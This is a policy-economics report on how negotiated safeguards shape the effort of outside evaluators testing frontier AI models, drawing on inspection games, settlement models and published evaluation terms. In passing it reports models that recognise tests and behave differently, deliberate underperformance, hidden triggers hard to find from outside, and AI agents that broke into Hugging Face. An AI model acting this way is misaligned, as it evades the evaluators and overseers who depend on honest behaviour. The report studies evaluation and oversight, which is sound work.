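# How negotiable safeguards affect the incentives of outside evaluators of frontier AI models

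## What do outside evaluators do, and where can a developer offer a safeguard?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, and its developer is the company that trains and releases it. Evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test some of these models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to give serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If a model turns out to have such a capability, the developer can add a safeguard, a measure that reduces the harm the capability can do, instead of abandoning the model. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, restrict who may use the model, or monitor how they use it.

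A model rarely shows the most it can do on a first request, so evaluators have to work to find dangerous capabilities, a process they call elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods: rewording prompts, training the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), getting past its refusals, and building software around it that supplies tools or lets it try again (scaffolding). AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much from a model as a motivated attacker might.

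A search that finds nothing therefore does not prove that nothing is there. The strength of the evidence depends on thoroughness, the probability that the evaluator detects a dangerous capability if the model has it. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a new model has some capability at 30%, and the evaluator's thoroughness is 60%. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%. With a thoroughness of 90%, it would fall to about 4%. A reader who does not know how thorough the evaluator was cannot tell whether a clean report is strong or weak evidence. Developers accept that a clean result is not proof. In a September 2026 revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. Clean results are also harder to interpret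 because some models recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### Two stages of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says its members' safety frameworks typically follow a two-stage process. The developer first does a capability assessment to check whether the model crosses a threshold linked to severe harm, for instance by giving substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon. If it does, the developer does a mitigation assessment, in which it applies safeguards, tests how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

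The developer's own staff run both stages, and evaluators can support either one. Some evaluators confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from its results. Others apply their own methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum states that outside assessment complements internal processes rather than replacing them. One would expect developers to take this position, but it also matches current practice.

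Safeguards become negotiable in the step between the stages. When a model crosses a capability threshold, release is still possible, and a discussion begins about which safeguards would be enough. The developer can offer safeguards in that discussion.

### One evaluation, from contract to release

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, has published enough about its work with OpenAI for readers to follow an evaluation from start to finish.

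The developer and the evaluator first settle which model will be tested, for which risks, for how many days and on what terms. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to assess a particular capability. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methodology. A developer can offer safeguards at this stage, before any tests are run. It can adopt a precautionary classification, treating the model as if it had crossed a threshold because testing cannot rule that out, and promise the safeguards required at that level. The two sides might then agree to spend more of the available days testing the safeguards and fewer testing the capability.

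Evaluators next need access to the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) of GPT-5.6 Sol and switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological queries. It also supplied a "railfree" variant with no filters and no trained habit of refusing. AISI regards this kind of access as essential, and also asks for fine-tuning and technical discussions with the developer's staff. A developer can contest these requests by citing security or trade secrets. According to Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the terms that OpenAI agreed with the evaluator Apollo Research in November 2026 let OpenAI withhold information for either reason, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. They also let OpenAI choose which staff Apollo may interview.

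Then SecureBio measured capability, using written tests of biological knowledge, multi-step computer tasks, and long conversations between the model and SecureBio's scientists. On a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On a task that measures whether a model can get around commercial DNA suppliers' screening, the railfree variant achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. The version with its refusals intact declined the task, so an evaluator with only that version would have learned little about the model's underlying ability. SecureBio had a similar problem in April 2026, when it tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off but the model's trained refusals still in place. The model refused so often on a protein-design benchmark that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

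A finding is a documented result that a capability or flaw is present. The developer can contest it, or accept it and offer a safeguard. A developer contesting a finding might argue that a test of pathogen knowledge measures general microbiology and provides little evidence about building a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum considers this a legitimate question to raise about any test, and SecureBio itself noted that the screening workaround would be inconvenient to carry out in practice.

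Tests of the safeguards belong to the second stage. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol both harmless biological prompts and high-risk ones that a model ought to refuse. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. After a result like this, a developer would naturally offer to fix the safeguards and have them tested again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this cycle of testing, fixing and retesting to NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A developer can also object that the evaluator tested a configuration that customers will never use. SecureBio conceded a version of this point about GPT-5.5, saying that with the filters off it could not tell how accurately the released product would refuse.

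SecureBio ran its safeguard test on GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. Any repair made in response to the 66% figure would therefore have come after the first users had access.

The evaluator then writes its report, and the developer usually sees a draft. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal but does not let them cut unfavourable results. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. The developer can therefore also offer a remedy at the draft stage, after the evaluator has finished looking for problems.

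Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. It considers the evaluator's report alongside internal tests, commercial deadlines and its own view of how much risk remains.

### Kinds of evaluator and their powers

Nonprofits do much of the published testing, including SecureBio, Transluce and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which specialises in how far models can work on their own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and much unpublished information, then approved which non-public details METR could disclose. A nonprofit's main power is to publish, but it can also turn work down. SecureBio reserves the right to do so where it thinks the protections against misuse of its tests are inadequate.

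Commercial firms have the same tools. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, is now one of them. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission, and setting up a team to build safety products (Apollo Research, 2026). The consulting firm Accenture entered the field in September 2026 by partnering with the developer Anthropic. Accenture staff are to work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, with access to internal systems and employees. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo, Transluce and the research lab Goodfire. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the four may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Mother Jones objected that this falls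 short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even employee-like access would let evaluators see more without giving them a say over release.

Government institutes have national-security expertise and sensitive information about real threats that other evaluators lack. AISI describes the purposes of independent evaluation as checking developers' claims, giving them feedback, advancing the science and keeping government informed, but does not include a veto. It also judged the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Public bodies can also hire evaluators. SecureBio, for example, belongs to a consortium that will supply tests over three years to the European Commission, which does not sell models.

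NPR found at the end of September 2026 that no law required developers to submit to third-party evaluation. Most evaluators can therefore advise, publish or withdraw, but they cannot block a release. This puts them in a weak position with developers long before they find anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

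### The ceiling that access and time set

Even a highly motivated evaluator can examine only what the developer gives it access to, for as long as the developer allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the level below.

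| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to it before release, including versions without safety training; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off | Topics in the training data, operating instructions, details of safeguards, summary claims about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, and see the probabilities behind its answers and how the filters respond | Also detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
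| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal states | Also full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Each deeper level of access can reveal things that the level below misses. An evaluator that can only prompt a model tries a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and the result depends heavily on which ones it chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that prompting does not. Inspecting internal states can expose abilities, or deliberate underperformance, that never show in the answers. A developer also cannot make up for withholding one kind of access by giving more of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a hidden trigger in a model is very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator that has the entire training set.

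How much of this an evaluator can do depends on time. By their account, an evaluator with one to three weeks can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests, build custom scaffolding or repeat a run that failed. The 20-business-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as appropriate for most evaluations. Actual windows are often far shorter. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, and that SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit but received only four, which is below the lowest level in the table. AISI's own timings, from before February 2025, range from a few days for automated tests alone to several weeks for the deepest work with human experts. Better automation may have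 shortened these since.

Longer visits do not solve the problem if evaluators also have more material to review. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site in total. They had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem in this case, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does embedded work, but its reasoning does not depend on that interest.

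Developers have reasons for these limits, since deep access could leak trade secrets or methods of defeating the safeguards, and a long evaluation ties up staff and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar measures. Their case rests on a review of earlier research and published evaluation reports. They did not run an experiment that varied access and counted the capabilities evaluators missed, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

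Access and time limit how thorough an evaluator can be, and its incentives determine how close it comes to that limit. Where the limit is very low, a keen evaluator and an indifferent one may file much the same report, which makes the effect of incentives hard to study. But access and time are themselves terms of the contract, and an evaluator that cares more about finding something could hold out for more days if it had the leverage.

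### Remedies before and after the finding

A remedy is a change that the party under examination agrees to make. In AI evaluation, it is usually a safeguard or a correction to the developer's risk report.

A remedy before the finding is one that the developer adopts or agrees to while the capability is still unproven. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's definition, a model has critical capabilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Any restriction that OpenAI placed on Astra because of that doubt, before a test had resolved it, was a remedy before the finding.

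A remedy after the finding is a safeguard that a developer offers in response to a documented result. For example, OpenAI would be offering one if it tightened its biological filters because SecureBio had measured a refusal rate of 66%.

The same filter could arrive by either route and protect the public equally well. But the evaluator may not search equally hard, since in one case it knows the safeguard is already in place and in the other its search produces the safeguard. The question is whether the possibility of a negotiated safeguard makes evaluators search more or less thoroughly, and whether it matters if the two sides agree on the safeguard before or after the finding. No published study appears to have measured this in AI evaluation, so an answer has to come from formal models of bargaining and inspection, experience in merger control, auditing and credit rating, and the recorded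 terms and results of AI evaluations up to late 2026.

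## How does the offer of a safeguard change how hard an evaluator searches?

An evaluator that wants to prevent harm has reason to search only as far as a finding would change what happens next. A day of testing can prevent a great deal of harm if a finding would stop a dangerous release, but much less if a filter already blocks most of that harm. The illustration below uses invented numbers, so it can show the direction of an effect and what the effect depends on, but it is not evidence about how real evaluators behave.

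### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an AI model has a dangerous capability with probability x = 0.2. If the evaluator misses the capability and the developer releases the model without a safeguard, the harm is H = 100. Without an evaluator, expected harm would be 0.2 × 100 = 20.

The evaluator chooses its thoroughness, a, on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching costs ½ × c × a², with c = 40. Because a is squared, each step costs more than the one before. Moving from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.2, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 3.4. There are no false alarms. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) also treats testing as a rate of detection, but its rate varies with the level of danger, while a single rate is enough here.

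The evaluator wants to make expected harm plus search cost as small as possible. Let V be the harm that a finding averts, which is the harm after a miss minus the harm after a detection. A small increase in a lowers expected harm at the rate x × V and raises search costs at the rate c × a. It pays to search harder until the two rates are equal, so

a = x × V / c

If a finding stops release, V is 100 and a is 0.2 × 100 / 40 = 0.5. The evaluator misses the capability half the time, so expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. The table shows the same calculation for other arrangements.

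| Case | Harm after a miss | Harm after a finding | Thoroughness | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A finding stops release | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| B. A safeguard adopted beforehand removes 80% of the harm, and a finding would still stop release | 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| C. No safeguard beforehand, and a finding triggers one that removes 80% | 100 | 20 | 0.4 | 13.6 |
| D1. A finding stops release only 30% of the time | 100 | 70 on average | 0.15 | 19.1 |
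| D2. An 80% safeguard follows 90% of findings | 100 | 28 on average | 0.36 | 14.8 |

In case B, the safeguard cuts thoroughness by four-fifths but still leaves the public much safer than in case A, so less search does not necessarily mean more harm. It does make a clean result less informative. Such a result lowers the chance that the capability is present from 20% to about 11% in case A, but only to about 18% in case B. This matters if someone later removes the filter or steals the model. Case B also depends on the developer still being willing to stop. If the developer treats the safeguard as a complete answer to any finding, V falls to zero, the evaluator has no reason to search, and expected harm is 4.

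Case C looks worse than case A, with less search and more harm. The comparison is a little unfair, because it puts no value on releasing a useful model with a safeguard attached. It also assumes that the evaluator can count on a finding to stop release, but few real evaluators have the power to ensure that. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* makes the related point that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to ensure that they improve safety.

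A negotiable safeguard can make the evaluator search harder when a stop is unlikely. An evaluator that expects only 30% of its findings to stop a release barely improves on having no evaluator. If the developer will instead accept a safeguard after 90% of findings, thoroughness more than doubles and expected harm falls from 19.1 to 14.8. The average finding then averts 0.9 × 80 = 72 units of harm, so the safeguard gives the evaluator more reason to search whenever the evaluator puts the chance of a stop below 72%.

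### When the safeguard is weaker than it looks

The favourable result in case B depends on the safeguard working. Suppose it removes only 30% of the harm, but the evaluator believes it removes 80%. The evaluator then searches at 0.1, and expected harm is 0.2 × 0.9 × 70 = 12.6, which is higher than with no safeguard and an evaluator that can stop release. If the evaluator knew the true figure, it would search at 0.35, and expected harm would be 9.1.

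If thoroughness stays at 0.1, the safeguard must remove at least 44% of the harm before the public does better than in case A. An evaluator that judges the safeguard accurately makes up for a weak one by searching harder, so any safeguard that works at all lowers expected harm. Offering a safeguard before the finding is therefore dangerous mainly because the evaluator may overrate it.

So testing the safeguard is part of deciding how hard to look for the capability. SecureBio's refusal test on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. An evaluator that had assumed Sol refused as reliably as the best models would have underestimated the harm a missed capability could do, although a refusal rate does not measure how much harm a safeguard removes.

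These differences would disappear if limited access and time kept the evaluator from searching as thoroughly as it wanted. With thoroughness capped at 0.3, it would search equally hard in cases A, C and D2. Incentives would still matter in case B, where it wants to search less thoroughly than the contract allows.

### Compromise and the value of knowing

A safeguard is a compromise between releasing a model as it is and holding it back. Economists have studied how having a compromise available affects an expert's willingness to gather information. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) gives an example in which an agent chooses an action for itself and a principal who has the same preferences about the outcome. There are two extreme states of the world, each with probability 3/8, and a middle state with probability 1/4. Each state has its own best action. Both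 parties lose 4 each if the chosen action is one step away from the best one, and 16 each if it is the opposite extreme.

An agent who doesn't know the state takes the middle action and expects to lose 3. Knowing the state would reduce the loss to zero, so the agent would put in effort worth up to 3 to learn it. If the principal forbids the middle action, an uninformed agent has to gamble on an extreme and expects to lose 7, while an informed one expects to lose 1. The agent would then put in effort worth up to 6. Forbidding the middle action doubles the incentive to search, but it guarantees a wrong decision whenever that action is right.

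Similarly, an evaluator that can always recommend release with filters has a tolerable option even if it has not looked very hard. If it must choose between release and no release, ignorance has worse consequences. But Szalay's argument holds only if the principal cannot lift the restriction once the agent has searched. A developer can offer a safeguard after seeing a draft report, whatever the two sides agreed at the start. Szalay also leaves out career concerns, which could lead an expert to search hard even without a restriction.

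Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, shows that removing options does not make information more valuable for every possible prior belief, except in special cases where the removed options, or all the remaining ones, were never worth choosing. This is compatible with Szalay's result, which needs the improvement for only one set of beliefs. Suppose an agent with Szalay's payoffs assigns 90% probability to one extreme state and 10% to the middle state. Learning the truth would be worth 0.4 to this agent if the middle action were available, and nothing if it were not. Ruling out compromise therefore encourages search when the evaluator is torn, but can discourage it when the evaluator already has a strong view.

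Whitmeyer also identifies which new options reduce the search for information. His example is a doctor who can put an injured hand in a cast or do nothing. Adding a conservative course of exercises partly replaces both choices, so a test that shifts the doctor's beliefs only slightly may no longer affect the treatment. Adding surgery, which makes sense only if the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, does not have this effect. By analogy, a general filter that seems adequate for almost any level of risk would weaken the case for further testing, while a severe restriction worth imposing only after strong evidence of a particular capability would not.

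### Fees, access and reputation

So far the evaluator has cared only about harm and the cost of searching. Real evaluators also have budgets to fill and relationships to protect. The illustration can accommodate these by adding R, what the evaluator gains privately from making a finding, and subtracting P, what the finding costs it:

a = x × (V + R − P) / c

An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays may lose its next contract after an unwelcome finding, which raises P. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors competing for contracts from the companies they examine may end up "rubber stamping". LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises a similar concern about independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify AI developers and would typically be selected and paid by them. Connecticut has created a pilot under which it may approve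 up to five of these organisations. Payment by an insurer should lower P, since insurers make money by estimating risk accurately. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the evidence on such alternatives as limited and does not recommend a particular payment model.

A developer can have this influence without paying evaluators, because it can restrict their future access to its models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access to them or facing legal threats.

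Negotiable safeguards could help here, because a developer is likely to resent a finding less if it leads to a fix instead of a cancelled launch. Suppose a finding that stops release loses the evaluator goodwill worth P = 40. Thoroughness in case A then falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If a finding that only triggers a safeguard loses it only 10, thoroughness in case C is 0.35, so the evaluator now searches harder with the negotiable remedy. The public still doesn't benefit, because the safeguard lets a fifth of the harm through. Expected harm is 14.4 with the safeguard and 14 with the stop. In case B, where a finding averts only 20, the evaluator would not search at all if it stood to lose the same 40. Some developers want to hear about problems before attackers find them, and may invite back the evaluator that found the most. The prospect of future access gives their evaluators a reason to search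 harder.

An evaluator may attract donors, staff and clients by building a reputation for finding problems that others missed. With R = 40 and no penalty, thoroughness is 0.7 in case A and 0.3 in case B, up from 0.5 and 0.1. This motive partly offsets the effect of a prior safeguard, because a striking result is still striking even if a filter would have blocked the harm. An evaluator that cared only about such results would search equally hard in every case. It might also look for whatever is easiest to publicise, which may not be the most dangerous capability.

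Evaluators also want developers and officials to regard them as fair, and false alarms damage that reputation. Continuing to search after a developer has offered a generous safeguard might damage it too. If it does, the offer itself raises P and weakens the search, even if the safeguard is poor.

The options open to an evaluator affect how much its choices reveal about it. *Constraining to Motivate* (2021) models a principal who must decide whether to keep an agent without knowing whether the agent shares its aims. In one version, the principal removes the moderate option, leaving only the status quo and an ambitious reform. An agent who shares the principal's aims can then keep the job only by choosing reform, which gives it a reason to find out whether reform is justified. An agent who does not share those aims stays with the status quo, gathers no information and loses the job. Removing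 the moderate option would suit an evaluator that answers to a regulator seeking the truth. It is much less reassuring where the developer decides whom to keep, since the developer may prefer an evaluator that accepts the compromise.

The party that hires an evaluator may see the findings but not how hard the evaluator searched. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses this problem for an authority that delegates monitoring and observes only the number of offenders caught. A low count might mean that few people offended or that the monitor made little effort. When several levels of effort would produce the same count, the authority can secure only the lowest of them. If the monitor strongly wants to reduce crime for its own sake, the authority can instead secure only high levels of effort. Two evaluators on identical contracts might therefore respond very differently to the same safeguard, depending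 on how much they care about the harm itself.

### When the developer adapts to the search

In the illustration, the chance that a model has a dangerous capability is fixed. This is reasonable for many capabilities, since they can emerge in training without anyone aiming for them. But a developer chooses whether to disclose its internal test results or spend money on safeguards, and it may choose differently if it expects the evaluator to check.

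The inspection game is the standard model of this kind of contest. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) describe a version in which a person gains g from a violation but pays a larger penalty, p, if an inspector catches it. Inspecting costs the inspector k, and catching a violation earns a larger reward, r.

Neither side can settle on a fixed course. If the inspector always checked, nobody would violate the rules, so checking would be pointless. If the inspector never checked, everyone would violate them, and checking would become worthwhile. In equilibrium, each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing its behavior. The inspector checks with probability g/p, and violations occur with probability k/r. A heavier penalty (p) therefore lowers the rate of checking but doesn't change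 the rate of violations.

A negotiated safeguard usually penalizes a developer less than a blocked release does. With g = 10, k = 4 and r = 20, the evaluator checks 20% of the time when the penalty is 50 and 50% of the time when it is 20. The violation rate is 20% at either penalty, so the share of cases with an undetected violation falls from 16% to 10% under the lighter one. On this reasoning, a negotiable remedy increases checking even where the threat to block a release would have been believable. This is the reverse of the step from case A to case C.

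The disagreement comes from what the evaluator gains from a finding. In the inspection game, the inspector's reward stays the same when the penalty shrinks, whereas in the illustration the evaluator values a finding for the harm it averts, so a weaker remedy gives it less reason to look. If the negotiated safeguard also halves the evaluator's reward, from 20 to 10, the violation rate doubles to 40%. Half the violations go undetected, so the share of cases with an undetected violation rises to 20%. The public is worse off even though the evaluator checks more than it did under the heavy penalty. If the developer loses less from the safeguard than it gains by cutting corners, it has no deterrent and violates every time.

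The paradox about penalties is also less firm than the formula suggests. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite groups whose members copy more successful peers, and found that violations fell when penalties were either high or only slightly above the gain, so moderate penalties were the worst choice. Real people depart from the formula too. Rauhut designed an experiment to test it in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), and followed this with *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015). *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes laboratory studies as finding that higher punishment does reduce inspection, but that offenders respond to it more than the theory predicts. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) attributes the deterrent effect to the limits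 of people's strategic reasoning.

In the basic game, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes it, each player chooses without seeing what the other does. This is another weakness of the game as a model of AI evaluation, because a developer that grants the access and agrees on the number of days has a fairly good idea of how thorough the evaluator can be.

### Two versions for AI

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to a pair of AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may flag its answers as wrong. They do not claim the equilibrium formula as new. Their version does include a cost for false alarms, which matters for evaluators whose findings developers dispute. The solver behaves well with probability

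(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

With a reward of 5, an audit cost of 1 and no cost for false alarms, the audited party behaves well 80% of the time. If a false alarm costs the auditor 3, that drops to 50%. Applied to people, this suggests that a developer that makes every doubtful finding burdensome for the evaluator can weaken its own incentive to behave well, even if the penalty for being caught stays the same.

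In the experiment, the solver wrote computer code or declined to answer, and the auditor tried to write a test that would expose a bug. When a controller adjusted the rewards for both as they learned, the share of samples in which the solver offered incorrect code fell from 62% to 29%. Under fixed rewards, it stayed at about 60%. On a separate set of 400 tasks, the adaptive method again produced fewer wrong answers than fixed rewards, but the solver declined more often and solved fewer tasks overall. Each variant had only one main training run, and software tests give much clearer feedback than a search for dangerous capabilities. The experiment did not measure how evaluators respond to safeguards, but it supports the idea that incentives for checking may need regular adjustment as the party being examined adapts.

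*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models something closer to the market for outside evaluation. Auditors first decide whether to invest in high-quality methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how safely to behave. High-quality methods cost an auditor 1 and, in the main example, catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. Low-quality methods cost nothing and never catch an unsafe company.

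Now suppose the government pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. Companies that adapt will behave safely when they face a good auditor, so a good auditor catches nobody and loses 1, while a poor auditor breaks even. Because successful deterrence removes the auditor's income, auditors learn not to invest, and unsafe behaviour returns.

A prior safeguard could have a similar effect on an evaluator that depends on its reputation for finding problems. If the developer has already dealt with the obvious ones, the evaluator has less to discover and less credit to earn. The motive that keeps an evaluator searching behind a single filter may therefore fade as safeguards improve over several years, at the same time as new capabilities require new tests.

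Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors unless they miss unsafe behaviour that later comes to light. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of good work, which is 1 in this example. With the same payment of 1.2, a good auditor facing companies that adapt nets 0.2, while a poor one lets unsafe companies through and forfeits its payment. In their simulations, the scheme reduces unsafe behaviour but does not eliminate it, because auditors sometimes grow complacent again.

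The journal version, *Both eyes open* (2024), adds that reducing the number of auditors from 50 to about 10 made no difference, but reducing the number of AI companies to about 10 weakened the benefit of the incentives. This is a problem for frontier AI, because only a handful of developers train frontier models. The proposal also assumes that a government can make companies accept an auditor and that someone can discover what the auditor missed. A safeguard makes that discovery harder, because a capability hidden by the filters may never cause the incident that would expose the miss.

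## What do economic models of settlements predict about later investigation?

In the previous section's illustration, the evaluator's belief about whether the model has a dangerous capability did not change. But the developer may know more about its model than the evaluator does, so whether it offers a safeguard can change that belief. Economists have modeled how this affects prosecutors and competition authorities, who often settle cases before they have proved anything. None of this work concerns AI, but it deals directly with remedies agreed before a finding.

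### An enforcer that cannot promise to keep looking

*Prosecutorial discretion and criminal deterrence* (Franzoni, 1995) models an enforcer, such as a tax office or a pollution inspectorate, that suspects someone of an offence. (Franzoni published a journal article on the subject, *Negotiated Enforcement and Credible Deterrence*, in 1999.) The enforcer can offer to close the case in return for a fixed payment. The accused knows whether he is guilty, but the enforcer knows only that he is guilty with probability x. If the accused refuses the offer, the enforcer decides how hard to investigate, which determines the probability, a, that it convicts him if he is guilty. The investigation costs ½ × c × a² and never convicts an innocent person. A conviction brings in a penalty, F. The enforcer maximises the money it recovers, net of its costs, and gives no weight to deterring future offenders.

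If there is no offer, the enforcer's best level of effort follows the formula for thoroughness from the previous section, with the penalty in place of the harm that a finding averts:

a = x × F / c

The enforcer convicts a guilty person 25% of the time when the penalty is 100, the cost parameter is 200 and the chance of guilt is 50%.

Now suppose the enforcer first offers to settle for 20. If every guilty person accepted, only innocent people would refuse, so the enforcer would have no reason to investigate a refusal. A guilty person could then refuse and pay nothing. If every guilty person refused, a refusal would reveal nothing and the enforcer would search at 0.25 as before. The guilty would face an expected penalty of 25 and would rather have paid 20. So in equilibrium some of the guilty accept and some refuse. Let r be the share who refuse. After a refusal, the enforcer's belief in guilt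 drops to

r × x / (r × x + 1 − x)

and it uses this lower belief in place of x when it decides how hard to search. The split settles where the expected penalty after a refusal, a × F, equals the offer, because the guilty are then indifferent between the two. Knowing all this, the enforcer picks the offer that brings in the most. As long as F is no larger than c, that offer is

q = (F² / c) × (1 − √((1 − x) / (1 + x)))

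and the share of the guilty who refuse it is

r = (√(1 − x²) − (1 − x)) / x

The table applies these formulas to the example. Its last column adds a case where the enforcer can commit in advance to searching at 0.25 after any refusal.

| | No offer | Best offer, effort not binding | Offer with binding effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the offer | none | 21.1 | just under 25 |
| Guilty who refuse | not applicable | 73% | none |
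| Belief in guilt when the search starts | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Chance of convicting a guilty person who is investigated | 0.25 | 0.211 | 0.25 |
| Net recovery per case | 6.25 | 6.70 | about 9.4 |

A binding promise to investigate those who don't settle would be valuable, because every guilty person would then settle. But the enforcer would have to spend money investigating people it knew to be innocent, and nobody expects it to do that. Without some outside commitment, the threat to investigate is not credible to the guilty.

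The enforcer searches slightly less thoroughly in the middle column than with no offer. If the penalty F is no larger than c, the formulas imply a fall of at most about 17%, whatever the prior belief. The fall is about 8% when the prior chance of guilt is 20%, the figure used for dangerous capabilities in the previous section. If F is larger than c and guilt is very likely, the fall can disappear, because the enforcer can then credibly threaten certain conviction even after a refusal.

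More of the guilty also end up paying something. About 27% settle and another 15% refuse and are later convicted, compared with 25% who are convicted when there is no offer. But the expected cost of being guilty and under suspicion falls from 25 to 21.1.

Franzoni also finds that the enforcer investigates less thoroughly after someone refuses a small settlement than after someone refuses a large one, because a person who won't pay even a small amount is more likely to be innocent. By analogy, an evaluator would have stronger grounds for thinking a filter unnecessary if the developer declined to add it even though it was cheap.

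### When people choose whether to offend

So far the chance of guilt has been fixed. In the full model, people consider how the enforcer will respond before deciding whether to offend. Franzoni compares the outcomes with and without settlements when nobody complies out of principle.

Suppose an offence is worth 12.5 to the offender, conviction carries a penalty of 100, and half of all people come under suspicion, whether or not they have offended. People are indifferent about offending when the chance of conviction after suspicion is 0.25, since 0.5 × 0.25 × 100 = 12.5. Without settlements, 50% of people offend, which gives the enforcer just enough reason to search at the intensity that produces this chance. With settlements, the enforcer searches equally hard after a refusal, but 60% of people offend. Some guilty people settle, so the offending rate must be higher to give the enforcer the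 same reason to investigate those who refuse.

The offer therefore reduces search when the chance of guilt is fixed and increases offending when people can choose whether to offend. A study that measured only how hard enforcers searched would miss the increase in offending.

Franzoni weighs the extra offences against the savings on investigations. He defines the social loss as the expected harm minus the money recovered, net of costs. Let H be the harm from an offence, T the offender's gain and π the chance of coming under suspicion, and let t = T × c / (π × F²). When t is below 1, which means that the penalty deters at least some people, settlements reduce the social loss only if

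H / T < (1 − t/2) / (1 − t)

In the example t is 0.5, so settlements are worth having only if the harm from an offence is less than 1.5 times the offender's gain. If H is larger than T, settlements help only when the penalty is low enough. They would usually make things worse for an offence whose harm is much larger than the offender's gain.

### When the firm makes the offer

In AI evaluation, the developer normally proposes the safeguard, and European competition law works similarly. A firm under investigation can offer to change its conduct. If the European Commission accepts, the change becomes a binding commitment and the case closes with no fine and no finding that the firm broke the law. *Unilateral Practices, Antitrust Enforcement and Commitments* (Polo and Rey, 2022) cites figures showing that 27 of the Commission's 47 decisions on abuse of a dominant position between 2004 and 2013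 closed cases this way.

Polo and Rey consider a firm that can adopt a business practice which may help or harm society. The firm knows which, and the authority does not. An investigation proves harm with a fixed probability if the practice is harmful, and never if it is harmless. The authority finds an investigation worthwhile when

chance of harm × chance of proof × size of harm > cost of investigating

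A commitment scales the practice down, reducing the firm's profit and the practice's effect on society by the same proportion. The firm offers the smallest commitment the authority will accept.

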